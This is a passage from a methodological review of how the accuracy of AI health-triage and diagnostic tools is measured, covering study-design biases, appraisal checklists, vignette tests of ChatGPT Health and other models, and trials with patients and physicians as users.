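The quickest way to test a diagnostic tool is a case-control study, in which researchers select people known to have the disease from one place and people known not to have it from another. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, write that such a study tends to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". The study leaves out the people in between, who are hard to classify and make up much of a triage service's work.

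Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One study tests 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another study of the same test in the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If one patient in ten has a bacterial infection, a family doctor who trusts the first study will expect 78% of positive results to be correct, but the second study's figures imply that only half are.

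A review of 184 real accuracy studies, cited by Pavlou and colleagues, found that case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio is the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by that of a negative one, so a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81. If the true ratio were a third of that, 27, a tool with equal sensitivity and specificity would have about 84% of each. In a million contacts, 10,000 of them emergencies, it would miss about 1,600 emergencies instead of 1,000 and raise about 160,000 false alarms instead of 99,000.

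That threefold figure is an average and doesn't apply to every test. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* reported a pooled sensitivity of 76.6% and specificity of 98.5% after excluding case-control studies, both close to the results for all the studies together. An auditor therefore can't divide every case-control result by three, but a case-control design is a reason to ask for a better study before relying on the result.

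Researchers can also make a test look more accurate than it is within a single clinic, by choosing which patients to include. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. When emergency clinicians scanned consecutive patients, sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 89%. Studies that did not enrol consecutive patients reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of at least 91.8%. They may have left out patients who were difficult to scan or whose results were ambiguous, though the studies could have differed in other ways.

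A study of a triage app can overstate its sensitivity by excluding users who abandon the questions or get no clear advice. Suppose 100 people with emergencies start a session, and the app gives clear advice to 90 and flags 81 of those as emergencies. Its maker could report a sensitivity of 90%, but the app flagged only 81% of the 100 people with emergencies. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an unclear result as a miss if the person is sick and as a false alarm if the person is well.

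### Who gets checked

A study can enrol every real user of a tool and still estimate its accuracy wrongly, because people the tool sends to hospital are tested there, while people it reassures usually aren't tested. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when the tool's result affects who gets checked against the reference standard.

In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 are ill, and the tool has a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%. The researchers check everyone who tests positive but only a random tenth of those who test negative.

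| | Ill | Not ill | Ill and checked | Not ill and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged | 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Tool reassured | 30 | 810 | 3 | 81 |

If the researchers use only the people they checked, sensitivity is 70 out of 73, or 96%, and specificity is 81 out of 171, or 47%. This calculation leaves out most of the sick people the tool missed and most of the healthy people it correctly cleared. The maker of a tool like this could advertise that it "detects 96% of serious illness" and explain the poor specificity as caution, even though the tool misses three in ten sick people.

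Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. In this example, 3 of the 84 reassured people who were checked turned out to be ill. Applying that share to all 840 reassured people gives 30 missed cases, which restores the true sensitivity of 70 out of 100. In general, let *f* be the share of all users whom the tool flags, *a* the share of checked flagged people who are ill, and *b* the share of checked reassured people who are ill. Then:

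corrected sensitivity = *f* × *a* / (*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*)

corrected specificity = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*) + *f* × (1 − *a*))

Here *f* is 0.16, *a* is 70/160 and *b* is 3/84, and the formulas return 70% and 90%.

The correction assumes that, among people who got the same result from the tool, the chance of being checked did not depend on whether they were ill. Random selection guarantees this, but routine care doesn't, because reassured people who get worse are more likely to see a doctor. Suppose that 15 of the 30 missed cases came back, along with 69 people who were not ill. The researchers would still have checked 84 reassured people, but the formula would now estimate 150 missed cases and a sensitivity of 32%. If most of the missed cases trusted the advice and stayed at home, so that the 84 included only one of them, the formula would give a sensitivity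 of 88%. Researchers can relax the assumption a little by making the correction separately within groups, such as age bands, if they have recorded whatever influenced the checking.

Even with random selection, the corrected figure here depends on three people. The 95% interval for 3 out of 84 is roughly 0.7% to 10%, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. A national study would have to check thousands of people who were given negative results to narrow that range much.

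Many studies avoid the expense by giving people the tool cleared a weaker check, such as a search of hospital records for later visits. In the example, suppose the records reveal 10 of the 30 missed cases and the researchers count the other 20 as disease-free. Apparent sensitivity rises to 70 out of 80, or 88%, and specificity rises slightly to 830 out of 920, or 90%. Because specificity still looks high, a reader has less reason to suspect a problem than in the earlier version, where it fell to 47%.

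*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) describes a large breast cancer screening trial in which a weaker check would have hidden many missed cancers. Both screening tests missed 81 of the 335 cancers, and the usual year of follow-up didn't reveal them. The investigators found them only because they had planned an extra period of follow-up. Without it, they would have divided the number of cancers each test found by 254 instead of 335, overstating each test's sensitivity by about a third.

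Acute illness becomes apparent sooner than cancer, but the length of follow-up still matters. With the 24-hour window that Sexton and colleagues used, the tool's reassurance would count as correct even if the patient's appendix burst on the third day. A month of follow-up would catch the burst appendix, but would also count illnesses that began after the call as the tool's misses.

### When the standard is wrong

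Mistakes in the reference standard can make even a perfect tool look poor. Suppose 1,000 people use a flawless triage tool and 100 of them need urgent care. A GP reviews the records, recognises 90 of the 100, and wrongly labels 45 of the other 900 as urgent. The tool flagged only 90 of the 135 people the GP labelled urgent, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%.

A GP's errors distort a tool's measured sensitivity more when the condition is rare. If 100 people in 10,000 need urgent care and the GP is as reliable as before, the GP's list of urgent patients has 90 correct names and 495 wrong ones. Measured against that list, the tool's apparent sensitivity drops to 15%. A panel of reviewers who settle their disagreements may help, especially if they can see what happened to the patient later.

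An imperfect standard can also make a tool look more accurate than it is, especially if developers trained the tool on GPs' past decisions, because it may make the same mistakes as the GPs. Pavlou and colleagues explain that measured accuracy can be too high or too low, depending on whether the test and the standard tend to be wrong about the same patients.

A test can appear less accurate than it is if the standard used to judge it is wrong. Early in the Covid pandemic, researchers compared chest scans with a single swab test and reported that the scans had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 25%. But a swab can miss the infection in its early stages, so some of the scans' "false alarms" may have been people who had Covid. The researchers acknowledged that the reported specificity could be too low for this reason.

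A reference standard is most circular when it includes the tool's own output, which produces incorporation bias. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans used to find blocked brain shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The standard was whether surgeons decided to operate, and the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. Evaluations of triage software can have the same problem when a clinician sees the tool's urgency rating before recording the "final" category against which researchers judge that rating. Hiding the rating until the clinician has recorded a judgement, known as blinding, prevents this.

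Incorporation can also happen when patients act on the tool's advice. Suppose a study counts anyone who went to an emergency department as having needed urgent care. In the first table, the tool flagged 85 of 100 urgent cases and wrongly flagged 180 of the other 900 users. If all 100 urgent cases go to hospital, and 90 of the 180 also go on the tool's advice, the study will count those 90 as correct alarms. Measured sensitivity then rises from 85% to 92% and specificity from 80% to 89%, only because patients followed wrong advice.

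### What the checklists catch

Researchers have standard tools for finding these faults. Appraisal tools help readers judge how far to trust a result, while reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose about a study. Even specialists can confuse the two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that its original submission wrongly described a reporting guideline as a tool for assessing bias.

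QUADAS is the main tool for appraising accuracy studies. Its second version, reproduced in a *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, covers most of the faults described here. It includes questions on whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design, and gave every patient a reference standard. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) succeeded it in February 2026. Reviewers using the new version first describe the ideal accuracy trial for their question, then judge how far each result falls short of it in four areas: the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis.

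They also rate each estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. This suits triage research, where one paper may contain a reliable estimate for routine requests and an unreliable one for emergencies. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes an extension, QUADAS-C, for claims that a tool does as well as staff. It adds questions about whether the tool and the staff assessed the same patients and whether either had access to the other's answers.

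An early use of QUADAS-3 suggests that it finds many flaws in studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, published in October 2026, reviews a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer. The reviewers rated 20 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias because of how the studies had chosen participants. They also found selective checking against the reference standard and studies that had dropped unclear results.

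*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) covers models that predict a health outcome, including tools that give the probability of a diagnosis. It sets out 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it. It also warns of data leakage, in which information from the development data gets into the evaluation and makes a model look better than it is. For a triage tool, this could happen if the developers had trained it on some of the patients used to test it.

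*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older list to suit AI. Several of the guideline's items would expose a spectrum effect. Under these, researchers should report how severe the disease was in those who had it, what conditions the other participants had, and whether the data match the population the tool is meant for. Researchers should also give the software's version number and state whether the people applying the reference standard could see the tool's results.

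A completed reporting checklist shows where a study reports something, but it doesn't guarantee that the researchers did it well. Authors can also leave items blank. One filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has page references for disease severity and alternative diagnoses, but none for the intended sample size, the analysis of errors and fairness, the study protocol, funding or commercial interests.

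Reviewers using appraisal tools can judge only what a study discloses. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST instead of a full PROBAST+AI assessment. Many of the studies it reviewed predated the new tool and lacked the details it calls for, so the ratings would have reflected "underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". The STARD-AI reporting guideline should gradually reduce that problem if journals enforce it, but *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the guideline's length and the speed at which AI changes among the obstacles. None of these tools helps with a claim that has no published study behind it, such as the accuracy of the tool in the Sussex pilot.

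The ratings also don't include a corrected figure. A reviewer who rates a study at high risk of verification bias knows that its reported sensitivity of 96% is probably too high, but can't tell from the rating whether the true sensitivity is 90% or 45%. To estimate the true sensitivity, an auditor needs to know how many people with negative results the researchers checked for the disease, how they chose them, and how many had it.

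## Tests on written and simulated cases

A vignette is a written patient case that researchers use to test a tool or a person. Whoever writes the case decides what is wrong with the patient, so researchers can check whether the advice was right without following up with users. They can also change one detail at a time. But the result depends on the mix of cases, their wording, and how researchers score the answers.

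### How researchers build and score a vignette

Researchers write a set of cases and ask clinicians to assign each one a level of care, which becomes the reference standard. They then enter the cases into the tool and count how often its advice is right, too cautious or not cautious enough.

In 2015 Semigran and colleagues used 45 vignettes to audit online symptom checkers. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined those vignettes with four newer collections and ran 914 cases through 12 language models. The models had to choose between home care, a doctor's visit within weeks, a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours and the emergency department. On the 2015 vignettes with one clear answer, the models averaged about 60% correct.

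Some cases have no single right answer. Linzmayer and colleagues recruited 20 emergency physicians, five of whom independently rated each case that lacked a usable label. The physicians disagreed too much to settle on an answer for 217 of 667 cases. Auditors who leave out such cases test the tool only on easier ones, but if they accept only one answer per case, they will mark some reasonable advice as wrong.

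Scoring is simple when the tool has to pick a level from a list, but when it replies in prose, someone has to decide which level the reply amounts to. Researchers with thousands of replies often use another language model for this. In a check of 132 replies, the model Linzmayer and colleagues used agreed with human raters 75% to 84% of the time. The two humans agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the uncertainty comes partly from the replies themselves.

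### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes by preparing 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They varied four details in each vignette: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion about how serious the problem was, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as cost. Each detail had two options, so each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 960 responses in total.

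Three physicians on the team set the correct answers from clinical guidelines, using the same four levels of care. They gave half the vignettes a single correct level and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of clear emergencies, a result that drew attention. In 33 of 64 responses to these cases, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It also over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to problems that people could manage at home, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. Most of this over-triage occurred in the versions without test results (61 of 64 responses, against 22 of 64 with results), and people at home seldom have test results.

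The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which covered two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 88% of the asthma responses and 16% of the ketoacidosis responses, so the overall 52% is the average of two very different rates. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 63% for that average, but it treats the 16 near-copies of each vignette as if they were different patients.

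Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. The team reported these results separately. Pooling them with the others would have lowered the under-triage rate to 33 out of 192, or 17%, even though the tool's behavior was the same.

The asthma failure still matters because it shows how the tool went wrong. The patient was a 36-year-old who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then played it down, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool identifies classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is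 likely to progress. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test on more illnesses, since the comparison rests on two conditions of one kind and four of the other.

### Relatives' opinions and crisis messages

Vignettes are most useful for testing the effect of changing one detail at a time. Some variants included a misleading comment, such as a friend saying "it's nothing serious". In the cases with two acceptable levels, the tool's advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with a comment and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a model that compares each vignette with itself. The raw share of shifts rose fourfold, so the odds ratio does not mean that shifts were twelve times as common.

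The comments also did less harm than the odds ratio suggests. Of the 32 shifted responses, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians had accepted, and the comments had no significant effect on clear cases. Some comments were false alarms rather than false reassurance, and 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. The experiment shows that a bystander's opinion can change a borderline decision, but not that it can stop the tool from recognising an obvious emergency.

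ChatGPT Health's crisis messages were more erratic. It can display a banner that links to a suicide helpline. For a 27-year-old who described thoughts of an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether such a person needs a helpline. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. These results are enough to conclude that OpenAI should have fixed the banner, even without knowing how common such messages are among real users.

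All these results belong to the version that ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, which used a model called GPT-5-mini.

### The same emergencies in four formats

The exam-like prompt in that test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, rely only on the message, ask no questions and state its confidence. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much such instructions affect the result. They gave six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, without any misleading comment or barrier to care. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

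The study presented the cases in four formats. The first was the original prompt, word for word. The second kept the original wording of the case but removed the exam instructions and let the model answer freely. For the third, a language model rewrote each case as a patient might put it, and the tested models again answered freely. The rewriting was meant to neither add nor drop facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The fourth used the same rewrites but required a single-letter answer.

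The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes recommended less than emergency care. A range means the two language models judging the free answers disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, exam prompt | Six models, exam prompt | Six models, original wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
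| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0–1 of 6 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models under-triaged 17% of these emergencies when they saw the exam prompt, 50% when they answered a patient's message freely and 21% when they answered it with a letter. Their accuracy over all 60 vignettes stayed between 79% and 84%, so an auditor who looked only at the overall score would have missed the change.

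Much of the 50% arises because the scale has no level for same-day care. For the asthma patient without test results, the models typically told the patient to be seen that day, within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department, and the judges scored this as "within 24–48 hours". No free answer on these four vignettes fell below that level. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones (the acids that build up in the condition) and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Whether this advice counts as a miss depends on what the patient does next.

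The two teams also disagree about the right answer for asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases their tool missed. The physician who audited the free-text answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought care within 24–48 hours was appropriate for the symptoms-only patient. The judgment of three physicians working from guidelines is better evidence than that of one, but a headline result that depends so heavily on one illness needed a larger panel.

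In the replication, the six other models were given the same exam prompt and sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16 responses. Those responses include variants that the other models never saw, but ChatGPT Health also under-triaged the plain variant. The format alone therefore can't explain the difference, and ChatGPT Health's model or settings probably contributed.

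An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models 17 new cases, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Free-text answers to patient-style messages were right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for answers to an exam-style prompt. On one asthma case, when three of the models had to pick a letter, they recommended the emergency department in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 runs. When they could write freely, each recommended it in all 25. But on the original 60 vignettes, free-text answers to patient-style messages did slightly worse than answers to the exam prompt (79% against 82%).

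The team argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but has since withdrawn this as a general claim. The first experiment used different cases and changed several parts of the prompt at once. Even the second experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because the models wrote new answers for each format.

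In a larger comparison, Linzmayer and colleagues tested both formats on 527 clear cases, and all 12 models under-triaged more often in conversation than when choosing from a list. For Claude Opus 4.7, under-triage rose from 7% to 26%. The models often opened with a mild recommendation, such as calling a doctor, and only later listed the reasons to seek emergency care. An app user who reads only the first line would get the milder advice, so the rate in conversation is probably more relevant for a tool that replies in prose.

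Neither format lets the patient reply. In the free answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% contained a direct question and 60% made more urgent care conditional on information the model had not been given. The researchers propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that every tool gets the same facts in response to its questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient because vignettes contain fuller descriptions of symptoms than real users give. Follow-up questions could fill in some of those missing details, so a scripted test is needed to tell whether theirs was lenient or harsh.

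### When the tool can ask questions

Microsoft has tested a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in a simulation that lets it ask questions. MAI-DxO directs a language model to play a panel of five doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version. Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never did, the second model invents a plausible result. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

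The journal *Science* published newer results in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases, while physicians with access to textbooks and online references found it in 36%. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best (*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026).

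On the hard cases, MAI-DxO was almost four times as accurate as physicians working without references, who scored 22%, and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians working with them. The second comparison is fairer because doctors have references in practice. They also have specialist colleagues, and hospitals would normally refer such cases to specialists, but Microsoft compared its system only with individual general physicians.

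The hard cases are 304 puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published to teach doctors. In the early version of the study, which used only these cases, Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure false positives because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that flagged a possible rare disease for every headache would not score worse on these cases, but it would send many app users for scans. The 83% is therefore strong evidence that the system can diagnose an obscure illness when it can order any test, but almost no evidence about which users it would tell to stay at home.

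The emergency department cases are closer to ordinary illness, but the patients, or someone acting for them, had already decided they needed a hospital. The system could order laboratory tests and scans, which a person at home with a phone can't supply. It was also naming a disease, which is a different task from judging how soon someone needs care. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently.

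In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested triage itself on 10,030 emergency department cases from the same collection of US hospital records. They compared a language model with written instructions to a similar model with added rules. The first tool under-triaged 13% of cases and the second 30%. Among patients in the most urgent of five categories, the tools under-triaged 67% and 85%. Almost all of the first tool's errors for these patients were by one category, but the second tool put 45% of these patients at least two categories too low.

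### Comparing versions of a tool

Vignettes can show whether an update has made a tool worse. A service can run a fixed set of cases through the old and new versions and look only at the cases where the results differ. Suppose the new version misses 12 emergencies that the old one caught and catches 2 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. The service would therefore have good reason to delay the update and investigate the 12 new misses.

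Each case needs several runs, but consistent answers can still be unsafe. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 vignettes 20 times through each tool. The tool with added rules gave the same urgency category every time, while the other gave its most common category in 85% of runs. But the tool with added rules under-triaged more than twice as often as the other in the larger set.

The cases also need to stay secret. Ramaswamy and colleagues released their vignettes so that others could check their work. This made the replication possible, but developers can now train on the vignettes. Nori and colleagues hid their 56 most recent cases from the system's developers until the developers had settled its design. Most of those cases were published after the models' training data ended. An auditor could publish some cases, keep the rest hidden, and replace the hidden ones regularly.

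Researchers cannot estimate a tool's miss rate in a population from a set of vignettes, however large, unless they know how often each kind of emergency occurs among users. ChatGPT Health missed 88% of the asthma cases, 16% of the ketoacidosis cases and none of the textbook cases. If one emergency in ten resembled the asthma cases, one in ten the ketoacidosis cases and the rest the textbook ones, the tool would miss about 10% of emergencies. If the shares were 40%, 40% and 20%, it would miss about 41%. The vignette results are equally consistent with both figures, and real emergencies include far more than six conditions.

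Even the correct shares would give the miss rate only for patients who describe themselves as clearly as a vignette does. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, lay users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice.

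## Experiments with patients and clinicians as users

Vignette tests leave out the person using the tool. A triage app can change a patient's care only if the patient describes the problem well enough and then acts on the reply. Suppose users give a tool enough information in 80% of cases, the tool gives the right advice in 90% of those, and users follow right advice 80% of the time. The tool then leads to the right action in about 58% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8), though its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy.

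An auditor has to evaluate the tool and its user together, and compare the result with what the user would have done without the tool. In a randomised user experiment, researchers give everyone the same cases and randomly assign each person to use either the tool or their usual sources. Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in education, medical knowledge and caution, so a clear difference in their decisions is probably due to the tool. If the researchers also run the tool alone on the same cases, they can measure how much less accurate people using the tool are than the tool by itself.

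### Ten scenarios at home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might suggest. Three groups of participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

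On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

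Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge" but that people struggle to get useful advice from it. This fits the results for naming conditions better than those for triage, where the models chose the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten even without users. Llama 3 was only slightly better at triage alone than with users, and the difference could have been chance.

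Users did no better than controls, but a model could still have improved or worsened people's decisions by a few percentage points without the trial detecting it. With 600 responses in each group, the difference between two groups is uncertain by almost 6 percentage points either way.

### Where the information was lost

Researchers can trace a relevant condition from the model's own answer, through the conversation, to the user's final answer.

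| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third. The second, larger drop came after the model had displayed a relevant condition.

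Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of the bleed around the brain. GPT-4o identified the emergency in one conversation and recommended self-care in the other. The researchers give this as an example of inconsistency, but only one of the two users had said the headache came on suddenly, a detail a triage nurse would have asked about.

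*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's raw story and a finished written case the "preformulation gap". Most vignette tests miss this gap because they start with the finished case.

Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were relevant. Users included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, 39% of which were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

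Bean and colleagues found that using a language model to simulate patients, a cheaper alternative to recruiting people, gave misleading results. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time, compared with 43% for real users. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten, while real people varied. The simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard. An auditor can use simulated patients to look for faults in a tool, but not to estimate how well the public will do with it.

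### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The participants read about symptoms they did not have, and nobody was frightened or in pain. This could have made the task easier, because the text contained every fact they needed, or harder, because they could not feel where it hurt, as someone with gallstones can. The scenarios covered only ten conditions, most of them common.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are also out of date. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that current models are significantly better at health questions, citing internal data on the models' mistakes. Such data cannot show whether users make better decisions. It is also uncertain whether the models' own triage has improved. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model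 versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran 45 vignettes ten times through each of 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Their paper came out in February 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models, so it's unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Other experiments test parts of the problem.

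Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, studied how information gets from the user to the tool. They randomly assigned 13,917 US Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user first. The interviewing versions' top five suggestions included the diagnosis a health professional gave, before or after the conversation, in roughly 72% to 78% of cases, significantly more often than the user-led version's did. This is good evidence that a tool can recover some of the information users leave out by asking for it.

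Verification bias makes the study weaker evidence about accuracy in the whole population. Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis from a professional, and people reassured by the agent's list of diagnoses were probably less likely to get one. Breda and colleagues, who worked at Google, also scored this list rather than users' decisions.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use a tool's answer. In March 2024, researchers showed 600 people in Germany a case, asked how urgent it was, and then showed them a result from either ChatGPT or Ada, a dedicated symptom checker. The researchers had entered the symptoms, so participants could not leave anything out. Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. For problems that could be treated at home, it rose from 13% to 37%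 with Ada and fell from 16% to 8% with ChatGPT. A dedicated tool can therefore improve people's decisions, but a result for one product is weak evidence about another.

Results also depend on what the user knows. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. Medical students have learned which symptoms matter and can reject an implausible suggestion, so the result probably doesn't apply to the public.

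People without medical training may not notice a poor answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians gave clearly different ratings to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. The groups were tiny, but the result illustrates why user satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) shows a similar difference between users' and clinicians' judgments on a larger scale. Participants who used a structured agent felt better prepared for an appointment than those who used a basic chatbot, though clinicians rated the two as similarly safe.

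### When a clinician checks the result

The clinical review that Clow and Hope promise for the NHS App would offer some protection against these failures, but only if the reviewer notices when the tool is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured how often physicians notice such errors. In their study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering a question alone, the physician saw the answer from CORA, the researchers' own AI system, with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could then keep or change the first answer.

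Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. But when a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. That figure comes from 48 decisions, so its 95% interval is wide (51% to 78%).

It also covers only cases in which the reviewer already knew the answer. Readers can use the counts that Chanda and colleagues report to work out what happened to all of CORA's errors.

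| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 (34%) of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. In 44 of the 92, their initial answer had also been wrong, and they corrected none of these. They also ended with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. Physicians with CORA did better than physicians alone but worse than CORA alone, which would have scored 87.5%.

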